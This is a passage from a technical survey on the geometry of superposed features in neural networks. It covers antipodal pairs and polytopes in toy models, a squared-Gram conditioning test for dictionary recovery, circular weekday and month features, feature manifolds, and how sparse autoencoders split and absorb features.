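Shi and colleagues consider the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Each is independently present with probability p and has strength 1 when present. If the model gives them opposite directions, the activation is x = z₁ − z₂, and the decoder estimates the features as ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Both estimates are correct unless both features are present, when x = 0 and the decoder misses both. The expected squared error is therefore 2p². Storing only one feature and always guessing that the other is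 absent gives an expected squared error of p, so the opposite pair is better whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.01, its error is fifty times smaller. A purely linear decoder doesn't have this advantage, because it leaves half the variance of each feature unexplained however rare the features are.

The same reasoning applies in more dimensions. If only feature i is present, at strength t, the reading for feature j is ReLU(t aᵢ·aⱼ + bⱼ). With zero bias, this reading is correctly zero unless aᵢ·aⱼ is positive, so the model can avoid all errors on such inputs if no two directions have a positive inner product.

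By a standard geometric result, at most 2n vectors in n dimensions can have no positive inner products among them, and 2n vectors can do so only as n mutually orthogonal antipodal pairs. With more than n but fewer than 2n features, the error-free arrangements split into orthogonal blocks, each with at most one more direction than it has dimensions, such as a triangle in a plane. This fits what Elhage and colleagues observed, that the average number of dimensions per feature stays at 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity. Pentagons (2.5 features per dimension) and antiprisms (2.67) exceed two features per dimension, so they must have some positive overlaps, which the model offsets with a slightly negative bias.

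This preference also works against random displacements. If a plane contains two orthogonal pairs, e₁, −e₁, e₂ and −e₂, tilting e₁ by 0.1 radians towards e₂ raises their overlap from 0 to about 0.1, and each of the two features then causes a false reading for the other. Gradient descent reduces the loss by undoing the tilt, unless a negative bias already suppresses these false readings. The random initial weights still affect which features end up paired and how the whole arrangement is rotated, but this rotation leaves every inner product unchanged and does not supply the independent displacement of each direction that the smoothed theorems assume.

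### The squared-Gram test, shape by shape

Since the shapes lie in orthogonal subspaces, the squared Gram matrix of the whole dictionary is block diagonal, with one block per shape, and its smallest eigenvalue is the smallest eigenvalue of any block. A single antipodal pair therefore brings the whole dictionary's score to zero.

The last three columns of this table are calculated from the angles of each shape, with all directions scaled to unit length. They are not results of the toy-model experiments.

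| Shape | Directions / dimensions | Fractional dimension | Most independent products a⊗a in its subspace | Squared-Gram score | Score with fourth powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 2 / 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 / 2 | 2/3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 / 3 | 3/4 | 6 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Pentagon | 5 / 2 | 2/5 | 3 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Square antiprism | 8 / 3 | 3/8 | 6 | 0 | 0.20 |

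The failures occur because the limit on the number of independent products applies to each block separately. The products of a shape that spans d dimensions span at most d(d + 1)/2 dimensions. A pentagon lies in two dimensions, so its five products lie in three and cannot all be independent. The total number of features is well within the limit for the whole space. Thirty dimensions allow 465 independent products, while a dictionary made only of antipodal pairs has 60 directions, one of pentagons 75 and one of antiprisms 80.

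A dictionary with k directions per dimension can satisfy the conditions only if it has no small, crowded blocks. Any block of d dimensions that holds kd directions must have d ≥ 2k − 1. At 32 directions per dimension, such a block must span at least 63 dimensions.

Making the features unequal would not raise the score above zero. Elhage and colleagues changed the frequency of one feature in a pentagon, and the pentagon stretched as the other four directions moved away from the feature when it was more frequent and towards it when it was rarer. When the feature became rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two antipodal pairs and the model dropped the feature. A stretched pentagon still has five directions in a plane, so it still scores zero.

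The last column of the table applies the test to a⊗a⊗a⊗a by raising each entry of G to the fourth power. For the pentagon, the matrix of second powers has eigenvalues 2.5, 1.25, 1.25, 0 and 0, and the matrix of fourth powers has 1.875, 1.25, 1.25, 0.31 and 0.31. Third powers are not enough for the pentagon's five vectors, because in a plane they span only four dimensions. Simultaneous diagonalization needs a tensor of order nine, with two blocks of fourth powers and one more index. In 768 dimensions such a tensor has about 9 × 10²⁵ entries, so this approach is mainly of theoretical interest.

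The k-th powers of an antipodal pair, a and −a, are linearly dependent at every order k, because they are equal if k is even and differ only in sign if k is odd. The pair also breaks the other requirement of simultaneous diagonalization, that no two directions be parallel.

Even so, the pentagon's failure is worse in practice than the antipodal pair's. In the fourth-cumulant tensor K₄, an exact pair ±a merges into the single term (κ₄(z₁) + κ₄(z₂)) a⊗a⊗a⊗a. If the whole dictionary consists of mutually orthogonal antipodal pairs, K₄ is the tensor of an orthonormal basis, which is the best-conditioned case. An algorithm would recover every axis but would not detect that each one contains two features. A method that uses the signs of the codes could still separate them. Fifth cumulants work less well for these pairs because the two terms have opposite signs and cancel completely if the features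 have equal weights.

For the pentagon, the fifth-order tensor does not contain enough information to determine the directions and weights. Within the plane it has six independent entries, but five directions and five weights make ten unknowns. A four-parameter family of other directions and weights produces exactly the same tensor, so no algorithm given only this tensor can identify the original directions and weights.

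The triangle fails FOOBI's extra condition on pair terms, as the previous section showed, but the tetrahedron meets it because its six pairs give six independent terms. The tetrahedron is therefore the only one of the five shapes that meets both of FOOBI's conditions.

### What a perturbation of size ρ would change

Suppose an adversary picks an exact antipodal pair, a and −a, and random noise then shifts them to a + δ₁ and −a + δ₂, where δ₁ and δ₂ are independent and have typical length ρ. Flipping a vector's sign doesn't change its even-order tensor product with itself, so −a + δ₂ and a − δ₂ give the same result in the test. The test therefore compares a + δ₁ with a − δ₂, which differ by δ₁ + δ₂.

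In many dimensions, two independent random displacements are almost at right angles to each other and to a. Their sum has squared length of about ρ² + ρ², so the angle θ between the two vectors is about √2ρ. After scaling to unit length, the squared Gram matrix has ones on the diagonal and cos²θ elsewhere. Its smaller eigenvalue is

1 − cos²θ = sin²θ ≈ 2ρ²,

and the smallest singular value of the products is the square root, about 1.4ρ.

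The pentagon gives the same result for a different reason. Displacements within its plane would achieve nothing, since five products cannot be independent in three dimensions. But the displacements point in all n dimensions and lift the directions out of the plane. Take coefficients cᵢ whose squares add up to one and for which Σ cᵢ aᵢ⊗aᵢ = 0. After the displacement, this sum becomes

Σ cᵢ (aᵢ⊗δᵢ + δᵢ⊗aᵢ),

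plus terms of order ρ². Each bracket has length of about √2ρ, and brackets for different directions are almost at right angles, so the whole sum has length of about 1.4ρ. The argument for the antiprism is identical. It also holds, to a good approximation, for a full dictionary of 768 antipodal pairs in 768 dimensions, where the estimate is 1.36ρ.

These polytopes are therefore no worse as starting points than two identical directions. They lose one factor of ρ, while thousands of directions that start from a single point lose two.

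As with nearly parallel vectors, we can calculate an implied ρ from a measured cosine. A cosine of −0.99 implies ρ = 0.1, and −0.9999 implies ρ = 0.01. But this calculation assumes that the displacement came after the pair formed. In the toy model, the weights start out random, and training then removes most of the deviation, so the relevant ρ can be close to zero.

### Do the shapes survive in larger toy models?

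Scherlis and colleagues studied a toy model with a quadratic objective in 2022. According to Shi and colleagues, its features are independent and have mean zero and variance one. Sharing dimensions lowers the loss only if E[z⁴] exceeds 3, the value for a Gaussian variable. That means the fourth cumulant must be positive, so in this model features share dimensions only when they also appear in K₄. The model still gives the most important features their own dimensions, drops the least important, and has those in between share. It favours one large block over the small polytopes that the ReLU model forms, so those polytopes may depend on the ReLU objective. A large block has room for far more independent products per direction.

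However, a ReLU alone is not enough to produce them. In *The Persian Rug*, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) trained ReLU models with up to 8,192 equally frequent and equally important features, using separate matrices for encoding and decoding. They multiplied the two matrices to get W, whose entry in row i and column j is the effect of feature j on the reading for feature i. In one model with 512 features, the diagonal entries were all close to 1.29, and the off-diagonal entries looked like noise with mean zero.

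To check whether a few large overlaps dominated, they computed for each row the statistic

Λ = Σ|Wᵢⱼ|³ / (ΣWᵢⱼ²)^(3/2),

with both sums over j ≠ i. The worst value in each model fell towards zero as the number of features grew. This is strong evidence against small polytopes. A feature in an antipodal pair has one large overlap and no others, so Λ = 1. For a triangle it is 0.71 and for a pentagon 0.61, and a feature that interferes with only k others always has Λ of at least 1/√k. In the smaller models, only those trained on denser data had such evenly spread overlaps, which leaves room for polytopes in small, sparse cases.

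If the directions are as random as their overlaps suggest, they would pass the test easily. The rough estimate that gave 0.5 for 24,576 random directions in 768 dimensions gives about 0.7 for 8,192 directions in 819 dimensions. But noise-like overlaps do not guarantee a pass. Cowsik and colleagues also built an artificial dictionary from selected parts of a Hadamard matrix, and its loss matched that of trained models. Their printed version has 256 features in 40 dimensions. The products of its selected parts almost certainly miss about a dozen of the 255 patterns needed for independence, so its squared-Gram score is zero. The problem disappears at larger sizes with similar ratios. Because the loss hardly depends on such details, training is less likely to remove random displacements here than in the small models.

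Because the encoder and decoder are separate, any invertible linear map can distort the feature directions without changing W, as long as the decoder applies the inverse. Such a map cannot make independent products dependent, but it can make them badly conditioned. Low noise in W therefore does not guarantee that A is well conditioned.

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea of orthogonal blocks more generally. It reports on 3,200 toy models trained with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions. In each model, the features' fractional dimensions added up to approximately the number of dimensions, which is the maximum possible. *Spectral Superposition* also proves that if the sum equals this maximum exactly, each feature direction lies in a single eigenspace of AAᵀ, and the directions in each eigenspace form a tight frame. The vectors aᵢ in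 a tight frame cover the space they span evenly, in the sense that Σaᵢaᵢᵀ is a multiple of the identity on that space.

This theorem does not imply that the polytopes are small. If all the eigenvalues of AAᵀ are equal, there is only one eigenspace, so the "block" is the whole space. The optimum that Cowsik and colleagues derive has this form, up to the linear distortion that separate matrices allow. A tight frame also does not determine the test score, since the triangle and the pentagon are both tight, but only the triangle passes. Ivanov and colleagues found that some features spread over several eigenspaces when the data were very sparse, and they confirmed the near-maximal sum only in toy models.

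The most regular large arrangements would do best on the test. An equiangular tight frame is a tight frame of unit vectors in which every pair has the same absolute cosine μ. Its squared Gram matrix has ones on the diagonal and μ² everywhere else, so the smallest eigenvalue is 1 − μ². Triangles, tetrahedra and antipodal pairs are all examples, and the antipodal pair fails the test only because μ = 1. A known frame of 28 directions in seven dimensions has μ = 1/3 and scores 0.89, even though 28 is the largest number of independent products that seven dimensions allow. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) notes that the dictionaries learned in several toy-model studies resemble equiangular tight frames. It also proves that, with a suitable bias, the toy decoder can identify exactly which features are present in such a frame, for any combination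 of up to about √n features of equal strength.

### Opposite columns in sparse autoencoders

A trained SAE could contain antipodal pairs even if the network has none. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, point out that standard SAEs allow only non-negative codes. Suppose the network represents grammatical gender along one direction h, with positive strengths for male and negative for female. They argue that an SAE needs two columns for this, one near h and one near −h, because it cannot use a negative strength. This argument predicts nearly opposite columns in D from the constraint alone, without measuring their cosines.

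The prediction also has an exception when almost every input is either male or female, because the SAE's constant vector c could then represent the female position and a single column could represent the shift to male. Two columns are sparser when most inputs are neutral, because both are then usually inactive.

Zhu and colleagues removed the constraint with the AbsTopK SAE, which keeps the k entries of largest absolute value and their signs. They trained it on four language models, including GPT-2 small and Qwen3-4B, and compared it with TopK, which keeps the k largest entries and sets any negative ones to zero. AbsTopK had lower reconstruction errors at most of the sparsity levels they tested. In one example, a single column had a positive strength for "man" and a negative one for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

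This improvement is only weak evidence that ordinary SAEs waste columns on opposite pairs. Allowing signs lets each column represent two directions, so an AbsTopK SAE has more ways to fit any activation even if the network has no two-sided features. The improvement also may not be robust. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that switching from TopK to AbsTopK reduced the error by about 30 to 40 percent on synthetic data but increased it on real activations from a language model and a vision model. It suggests that differences in training may explain the disagreement.

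An opposite pair in D has two possible explanations, and this is the main difficulty for the smoothed guarantees. The network's dictionary, A, may contain one direction with signed strengths. A then has no antipodal pair and may pass the test even though D fails it. Or the network may give two separate features opposite directions, as the toy models do, in which case A fails too. If the two features never occur together, both descriptions produce exactly the same activations, so no amount of data can distinguish them.

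## What do circular and multidimensional features change?

Some features seem to need more than one dimension. If a model places the seven days of the week around a circle, we can describe them as seven directions in a plane or as one two-dimensional feature whose angle gives the day. The seven directions fail the squared-Gram test if they lie entirely in the plane, but they can pass if each has a large enough component outside it. Continuous features, such as temperature, are harder to handle because no finite list of directions describes them exactly.

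### Circles for weekdays and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used SAEs to search for such features. They call a multidimensional feature irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. For example, a position on a map may be reducible because latitude and longitude can vary independently.

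Engels and colleagues based their search on how an SAE would represent a feature that fills a plane. Two decoder columns are enough to span the plane, but both would then be active on almost every input. The sparsity penalty favours many columns at different angles with only a few active at once, and neighbouring columns then have high cosine similarity. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped columns by cosine similarity and reconstructed activations from one group at a time. They plotted the reconstructions along their principal components, the orthogonal directions in which the data vary most.

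In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, three of the groups showed the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle. Mistral 7B, a larger model, also had circles for days and months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured intensity and set the radius of the circle, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

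To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems. Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143, and GPT-2 solved only 8 and 10, although it has the circles too. In the two larger models, the researchers moved the activation at the day or month token to another position on its circle and replaced the rest of the activation with an average over prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. In Mistral 7B, the plane from the SAE columns worked nearly as well as a plane fitted directly to the activations.

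These interventions show that the plane carries the day or month, but a model could still do the arithmetic elsewhere. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving around the circle of months. When they copied the internal result of "6+8=" into a prompt about months, the model answered February about as reliably as it normally answers such questions.

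The sum appears at layer 18, while the circle for the answer appears only at layers 22 to 25. The model computes the sum using other circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The numbers 3 and 13 have the same position on the circle of period 10, so the model needs other components to tell them apart. A dictionary with one column per number would therefore have many columns that share several planes.

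### A curve for counting characters

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied a feature with many more values in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. To break lines in fixed-width text, the model must track the number of characters since the last line break. The researchers averaged the model's early-layer activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six principal components account for 95 percent of their variance. Changing the activation only within this six-dimensional space changed where the model broke lines.

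Gurnee and colleagues' learned dictionary had 10 million features, ten of which covered the curve. Each of the ten is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and for most counts, two are active. Interpolating between the ten features' directions reproduces the curve closely, with slight kinks near each direction. Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten features and the curve as two descriptions of the same object.

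The cosine between two directions on the curve rises and falls with the distance between their counts. It is positive for neighbouring counts, negative for counts further apart, and positive again for counts further apart still. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced this pattern without a language model. They started with vectors around a circle in 150 dimensions, each similar only to its neighbours, and kept the five dimensions that best preserved the similarities. Compression alone can therefore produce highly regular overlaps.

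### Why correlated features share a plane

The small polytopes of the previous section came from models whose features occurred independently. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of ReLU autoencoder on word statistics from Wikipedia. Each input is a list of zeros and ones showing which of 10,000 frequent words occur in a short stretch of text. The words are the features, so the true codes are known, and the columns of the encoder matrix are the feature directions.

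Overlap between two words' directions can help if the words often occur together. "December" raises the reading for "Christmas", which is often correct. Prieto and colleagues found that in 81 percent of the samples containing "Beatles", the model reconstructed the word better from its usual context than from the word alone. When the same context occurs without the word, the ReLU and a negative bias suppress the false reading.

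A linear autoencoder with m dimensions shows why this leads to circles. Its best solution projects the data onto their top m principal components. January occurs with December and February more often than with August, so the correlations between months follow the yearly cycle. The leading principal components are then a sine and a cosine, which place the months on a circle. The ReLU model with 1,000 dimensions also placed the months on a circle, and a linear decoder recovered the months from it almost perfectly.

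Two conditions make ReLU models more likely to reach this solution. A narrow bottleneck leaves too few dimensions to keep the words apart. Weight decay penalizes the sum of squared weights during training, which discourages long feature directions. If each word needs a direction of about unit length, 10,000 words add about 10,000 to that sum, whereas a projection onto m dimensions adds only m. In the experiments, words clustered by meaning when the model had 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but reappeared at that size when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

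In a smaller experiment, Prieto and colleagues gave a ReLU model 12 artificial features with circular correlations. With fewer than six dimensions, the model arranged the features as the linear solution does. With six to ten, it formed antipodal pairs, and with 12 it gave every feature its own dimension. The squared-Gram score is zero for two to four dimensions because they allow at most ten independent products for the 12 features. It is also zero for six to ten dimensions, because of the antipodal pairs, and one for 12 dimensions.

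Some circles don't come from co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to say in which direction one American city lies from another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so co-occurrence could not shape the geometry. The network still learned a map, and a linear probe fitted to some cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98. The natural dictionary here has two columns, one per coordinate, instead of 1,000 columns for 1,000 cities. A network that adds numbers on a circle can likewise represent them with a sine and a cosine. If the two columns are orthogonal, they pass the squared-Gram test perfectly, but their codes are not independent because sin² + cos² = 1.

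### How much of each direction lies in the plane

We calculated how badly a shared plane affects the test using geometry, not measurements on models. As with the pentagon, the products from a shared plane span only three dimensions, so for seven evenly spaced directions the squared Gram matrix has eigenvalues 3.5, 1.75, 1.75 and four zeros.

Now suppose that a share c of each direction's squared length lies in the plane, and that the remaining parts are mutually orthogonal. If θ is the angle between two directions as seen in the plane, their inner product is c·cos θ. Squaring the entries gives

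G∘G = c²(P∘P) + (1 − c²)I,

where P is the Gram matrix of the directions when flattened into the plane and scaled back to unit length, ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and I is the identity. With four or more directions, P∘P has a zero eigenvalue, so the squared-Gram score is exactly 1 − c².

| Share c in the plane | Squared-Gram score | Displacement ρ that would give this share |
|---|---|---|
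| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |

The last column assumes that the directions started in a plane and that random displacements then moved them out of it. For small ρ, the score is about 2ρ², the same as for a displaced antipodal pair or pentagon.

With the intensity component, which turns the circle into a cone, seven weekdays or twelve months would still score zero. Three dimensions allow six independent products, but all directions on a circular cone satisfy one quadratic equation, which leaves five. If part of each direction lies outside the three dimensions, the formula applies again, with c as the share inside them.

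A plot can show a clean circle even when c is small. Suppose twelve directions each have a tenth of their squared length in a shared plane, at evenly spaced angles, and their remaining components are mutually orthogonal. The first two principal components show a perfect circle, because the directions overlap only in that plane, yet the score is 0.99. The published plots of weekdays and months are therefore compatible with both good and bad conditioning.

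The main text of Engels and colleagues' paper does not give c for these circles. The nearest published figure is the 95 percent for character counts. If we treat it as c = 0.95 for a six-dimensional space, which allows 21 independent products, the formula gives a score of about 0.10 for 150 directions. That score is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that the remaining 5 percent is orthogonal from one count to the next, whereas neighbouring counts are likely to have similar activations in that remainder too. The ten learned features could pass, since ten is less than 21.

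A model's width may matter more than whether its features form a circle. In Prieto and colleagues' experiments, the directions for the months became nearly orthogonal as the model grew wider, while those for the Roman numerals from one to ten still overlapped in an ordered pattern. Frequent features in a wide language model might therefore have a small c even if their plots show a circle. Measuring c would take little more than the Gram matrix of the seven weekday or twelve month directions, provided we can agree on how to identify those directions.

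### A continuous curve has no finite dictionary

A continuous feature does not determine a unique set of dictionary columns. Its activations form a smooth curve or surface, which researchers call a feature manifold. A circle, for example, has a different direction for every angle, so a dictionary that represents each activation with a single column needs infinitely many columns. Two columns can span the circle's plane, but their codes are then neither sparse nor independent. A compromise with ten or a hundred columns fits the data equally well at any rotation, so the dictionary is not identifiable even with unlimited samples.

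The smoothed model also makes little sense here. It requires each direction to move independently, but neighbouring points on a curve that did so would no longer form a curve. The whole curve could move at random, but this would leave the overlaps between nearby directions almost unchanged.

Low-order tensors cannot distinguish a continuous circle from some finite arrangements. Suppose the directions for the seven days of the week are evenly spaced in a plane, and the days are equally frequent, have the same distribution of strengths, and occur one at a time. If we project the activations onto any line in the plane, the average k-th power for k below seven is the same however we rotate the seven directions, and the same as for a continuous circle. Tensors of order four or five can therefore reveal at most the plane, not the seven directions. Components of the directions outside the plane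 would supply the missing information. So would sparsity, because each activation lies on one of seven rays, which a clustering method could find.

SAEs commonly tile a curve, covering it with columns that are each active on one stretch. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a circle. The loss kept falling slightly as they added columns, up to several dozen. An SAE might therefore tile a common manifold with columns it could have used for rarer features.

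They modelled this as dividing columns among features. Suppose the i-th most common feature has frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and the loss on a manifold with n columns falls as 1/n^β. If β is smaller than α, the common manifolds take up a growing share of the columns. In one simulation with a single manifold, an SAE with 100 million columns found only 3 million features. Such an SAE would miss most of the network's dictionary, even if the missing part was well conditioned.

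It is unclear whether real SAEs behave this way. Michaud and colleagues estimated an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 from how often SAE columns are active, and a β of about 0.05 for hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. Those values would imply the bad outcome. But when they also let the feature's strength vary, so that the points no longer lay on a thin shell, the loss stopped improving at about two columns per dimension. The columns probably formed a set of axes with one column for each sign. This avoids the waste but fills D with antipodal pairs. Varying strength may be the more realistic case, since the weekday clusters in GPT-2 do vary in strength.

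Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish tiling from capture, in which a small fixed group of columns spans the whole manifold. They trained SAEs with 512 columns on known manifolds in 128 dimensions. Capture was best when the SAE used about four active columns per input, which matched the sparsity of the data. With more active columns, many redundant columns responded to each point, which they call dilution. They report that SAEs on real models also mix tiling and capture. They think this could explain why SAEs with different random starts learn different columns, since many tilings describe the same manifold equally well.

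These results suggest changing the target from directions to subspaces. Bhalla and colleagues prove that an idealized sparse decoder captures a manifold in k dimensions, up to an error proportional to the SAE's reconstruction error, if k columns of D span those dimensions and the coherence of D is below 1/(2k − 1). This limit is 1/3 for a plane and 1/11 for the six-dimensional space of character counts. Even 24,576 random directions in 768 dimensions have a coherence of about 0.2, which is above the second limit. The coherence of a finely tiled dictionary exceeds both limits because its neighbouring columns are almost parallel. The theorem concerns decoding more than dictionary learning because it assumes that D already contains suitable columns.

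Another option is to build the structure into the dictionary. Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators*, represent each concept as a kernel, a pattern that can appear at different positions. The equivalent ordinary dictionary has one column for every shift of every kernel. Classical theory guarantees a unique code if fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) coefficients are active within any window the size of a kernel, where μ is the coherence. Neighbouring shifts of a smooth kernel are almost parallel. If their cosine is 0.98, the limit is 1.01, so only one coefficient may be active. If shifts of the same kernel could be ignored and the cosine between different kernels were 0.31, the limit would be 2.1, so two could be active.

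On synthetic data generated from shifted kernels, the method of Tolooshams and colleagues recovered the kernels with an error that approached zero. It had to learn only one kernel per concept because its model of the data already included the shifts. Near-parallel columns are therefore less of an obstacle when we know the rule that generates them. The experiment did not involve a language model, and for language models we rarely know the rule.

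### Are the weekdays continuous?

If the weekdays are seven separate states, they have a finite dictionary. Engels and colleagues found some evidence of continuity in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced such shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but reached a different conclusion.

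For explicit clock times, the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. Gupta and colleagues then moved the activation along the ring, up to halfway to the next day, in prompts where the answer was an hour. This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas a change of the same size in a direction outside the plane moved it by one to two hours.

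A small change at layer 2 affected layer 28 least when the activation was near one of the seven days, and more when it was between them. The regions of weak effect extended inwards and outwards from the ring like spokes. When a prompt expressed uncertainty between two days, the activation mostly moved inwards along one spoke instead of around the ring. This fits a code with seven directions and variable strengths.

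Natural text gave a similar result. Activations for the same day had a typical spread of 0.65 times the ring's radius. Most of that spread came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted the common shift, the spread fell to 0.23 times the radius and seven clusters appeared.

For weekdays, seven directions are a reasonable recovery target, although their conditioning is unknown. The sensitivity measurements are weaker evidence, since Gupta and colleagues note that low sensitivity may not reliably mark the states a model normally uses. Their results also may not carry over to colours or temperatures, which vary continuously. Character counts are whole numbers, but the learned features overlap so much that 150 separate states seem unlikely.

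Bhalla and colleagues point to smooth changes in a model's output as they move activations from one value to another, but this is weak evidence of continuity by itself. Gupta and colleagues saw smooth changes when they moved the weekday activation at layer 28, close to the output, but a series of steps when they moved it at layer 2.

### How common are these features?

A single flat circle gives the whole dictionary a squared-Gram score of zero, but in practice it may affect mainly the directions in its plane. If the products from that plane are independent of all the others, simultaneous diagonalization of an exact tensor still recovers the directions outside it. This guarantee is weaker for an inexact tensor, because the theorems' error bounds depend on the worst-conditioned part of the dictionary. The number of features that lie on circles and curves therefore matters.

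Direct searches have found few multidimensional features. Engels and colleagues, who found the weekday circles, inspected about 2,000 clusters from Mistral 7B, and only weekdays and months looked clearly interesting. They say they do not know whether such features are rare, have more than two dimensions, or were missed by their clustering method.

Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that the circles are probably typical. Two-dimensional shapes are the easiest to plot, and earlier work on modular addition had led researchers to look for circles, so other structures could have gone unnoticed. Two-dimensional maps of SAE features also show rich patterns that a random arrangement would not produce. These are good reasons to distrust a low count of multidimensional features, but they don't show how many there are.

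Bhalla and colleagues found curved arrangements in Llama-3.1-8B for ages, temperatures, days, colours and other concepts, and they call manifolds ubiquitous. However, they chose concepts that vary along a scale and wrote prompts in which little else changed. Their results show that many ordered concepts have this geometry, but not what fraction of all features has it.

If an SAE tiles a manifold heavily, many of its columns should be almost parallel, so the cosines between columns partly test for tiling. Michaud and colleagues looked at each column's nearest neighbour in Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. The cosines were well above those between random directions, but few were extremely high. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 columns with a neighbour at a cosine above 0.97. In the SAE they examined more closely, each such neighbour was dead, meaning that it was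 not active on any of more than 250 million tokens.

This makes it unlikely that finely tiled manifolds take up most of those dictionaries. The dictionaries could still contain many manifolds with a few widely spaced columns each. The ten character-count features show that a manifold can be represented this way, and a search for nearly parallel columns could miss such manifolds.

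## What do feature splitting and hierarchy do to the directions?

Many groups of similar SAE columns belong to a hierarchy rather than a circle or curve, with a general concept such as "animal" covering narrower ones such as "bird" and "fish". These columns may overlap because the network's own directions for related concepts overlap, or because SAE training favours overlapping columns even if the network's directions are orthogonal.

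### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when several narrow columns in a large SAE replace one broad column in a smaller SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) recounts an example from Bricken and colleagues (2023). A small SAE had one column for base64, an encoding that writes arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A larger SAE had three, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

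Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. As a rule of thumb, they counted a column in the larger SAE as new if its cosine with every column in the smaller one was below 0.7. In the step from 768 to 1,536 columns, 657 of the larger SAE's columns (43 percent) were new. Adding a new column to the smaller SAE tended to reduce its error, while adding one of the others tended to increase it because the SAE then represented the same information twice.

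Both SAEs describe the same layer of the same network, so the change from one column to several comes from the SAE's size. It does not show whether the network itself has one direction for base64, three, or all four.

Absorption is harder to notice. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studied columns that track a word's first letter. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, one column was active on most words starting with S but not on "short", where a column for that word was active instead. The "short" column's cosine with the "starts with S" direction found by a linear probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main column's. But it was active about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction. Switching the "short" column off damaged the model's ability to name the word's first letter, but this effect was no longer significant after the S component was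 removed from the column.

To find the cause, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data with four features in orthogonal directions. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four directions. They then made feature 1 occur only when feature 0 did. The SAE's column for feature 1 became the sum a₀ + a₁, and its column for feature 0 was active only when feature 1 was absent.

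The sparsity penalty explains this result. Suppose both features are present at strength 1 and their directions are orthogonal. Two separate unit-length columns need strengths that add up to 2, while one column along a₀ + a₁ gives the same reconstruction with a strength of √2 (about 1.41). The sum of two vectors is shorter than their combined lengths unless they point in the same direction, so using the single column lowers the penalty at any other angle.

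*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) proves more generally that, in dictionary learning with this kind of penalty, an optimal dictionary cannot contain a feature that is active only when another one is, unless the two have the same direction. Splitting and absorption both avoid such pairs by producing columns that are never active together. Dorrell found no violating pairs among about 3,700 active columns of an SAE for GPT-2 small, but some appeared when he ran the same SAE on French text or computer code. The absence of parent-child pairs in D is therefore not evidence that the network lacks hierarchies.

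Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. Their absorption rate is the number of absorbed cases divided by the number of tokens whose first letter the probe identifies correctly. The rate was higher in SAEs with more columns and in those with sparser codes. They consider it an underestimate because it counts only cases where the main columns are completely inactive and one other column clearly dominates.

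In the artificial example, the network's dictionary A is orthonormal and has a squared-Gram score of 1, the best possible. The learned dictionary D has columns a₀ and a₀ + a₁, whose cosine of 0.71 lowers its score to 0.5. The SAE gets one direction wrong by 45 degrees even though A is perfectly conditioned. The example violates the theorems' assumption that the codes are independent, because the child feature never occurs without its parent.

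### Columns made of other columns

An SAE can likewise use one active column instead of two whenever two features occur together, even if neither implies the other. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six columns, one for each colour and shape, so that a blue square activates two. A larger SAE can use nine, one for each combination, which gives a sparser code for the same information because only one column is active at a time.

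Nine such combinations are less of a problem for the test than their linear dependence suggests. If the six basic directions are orthonormal, the nine sums span only five dimensions, but their squared-Gram score is still 0.5, because each product a⊗a contains a colour-shape term that none of the others has. A dictionary that also included the six basic directions, for fifteen columns in all, would score about 0.18.

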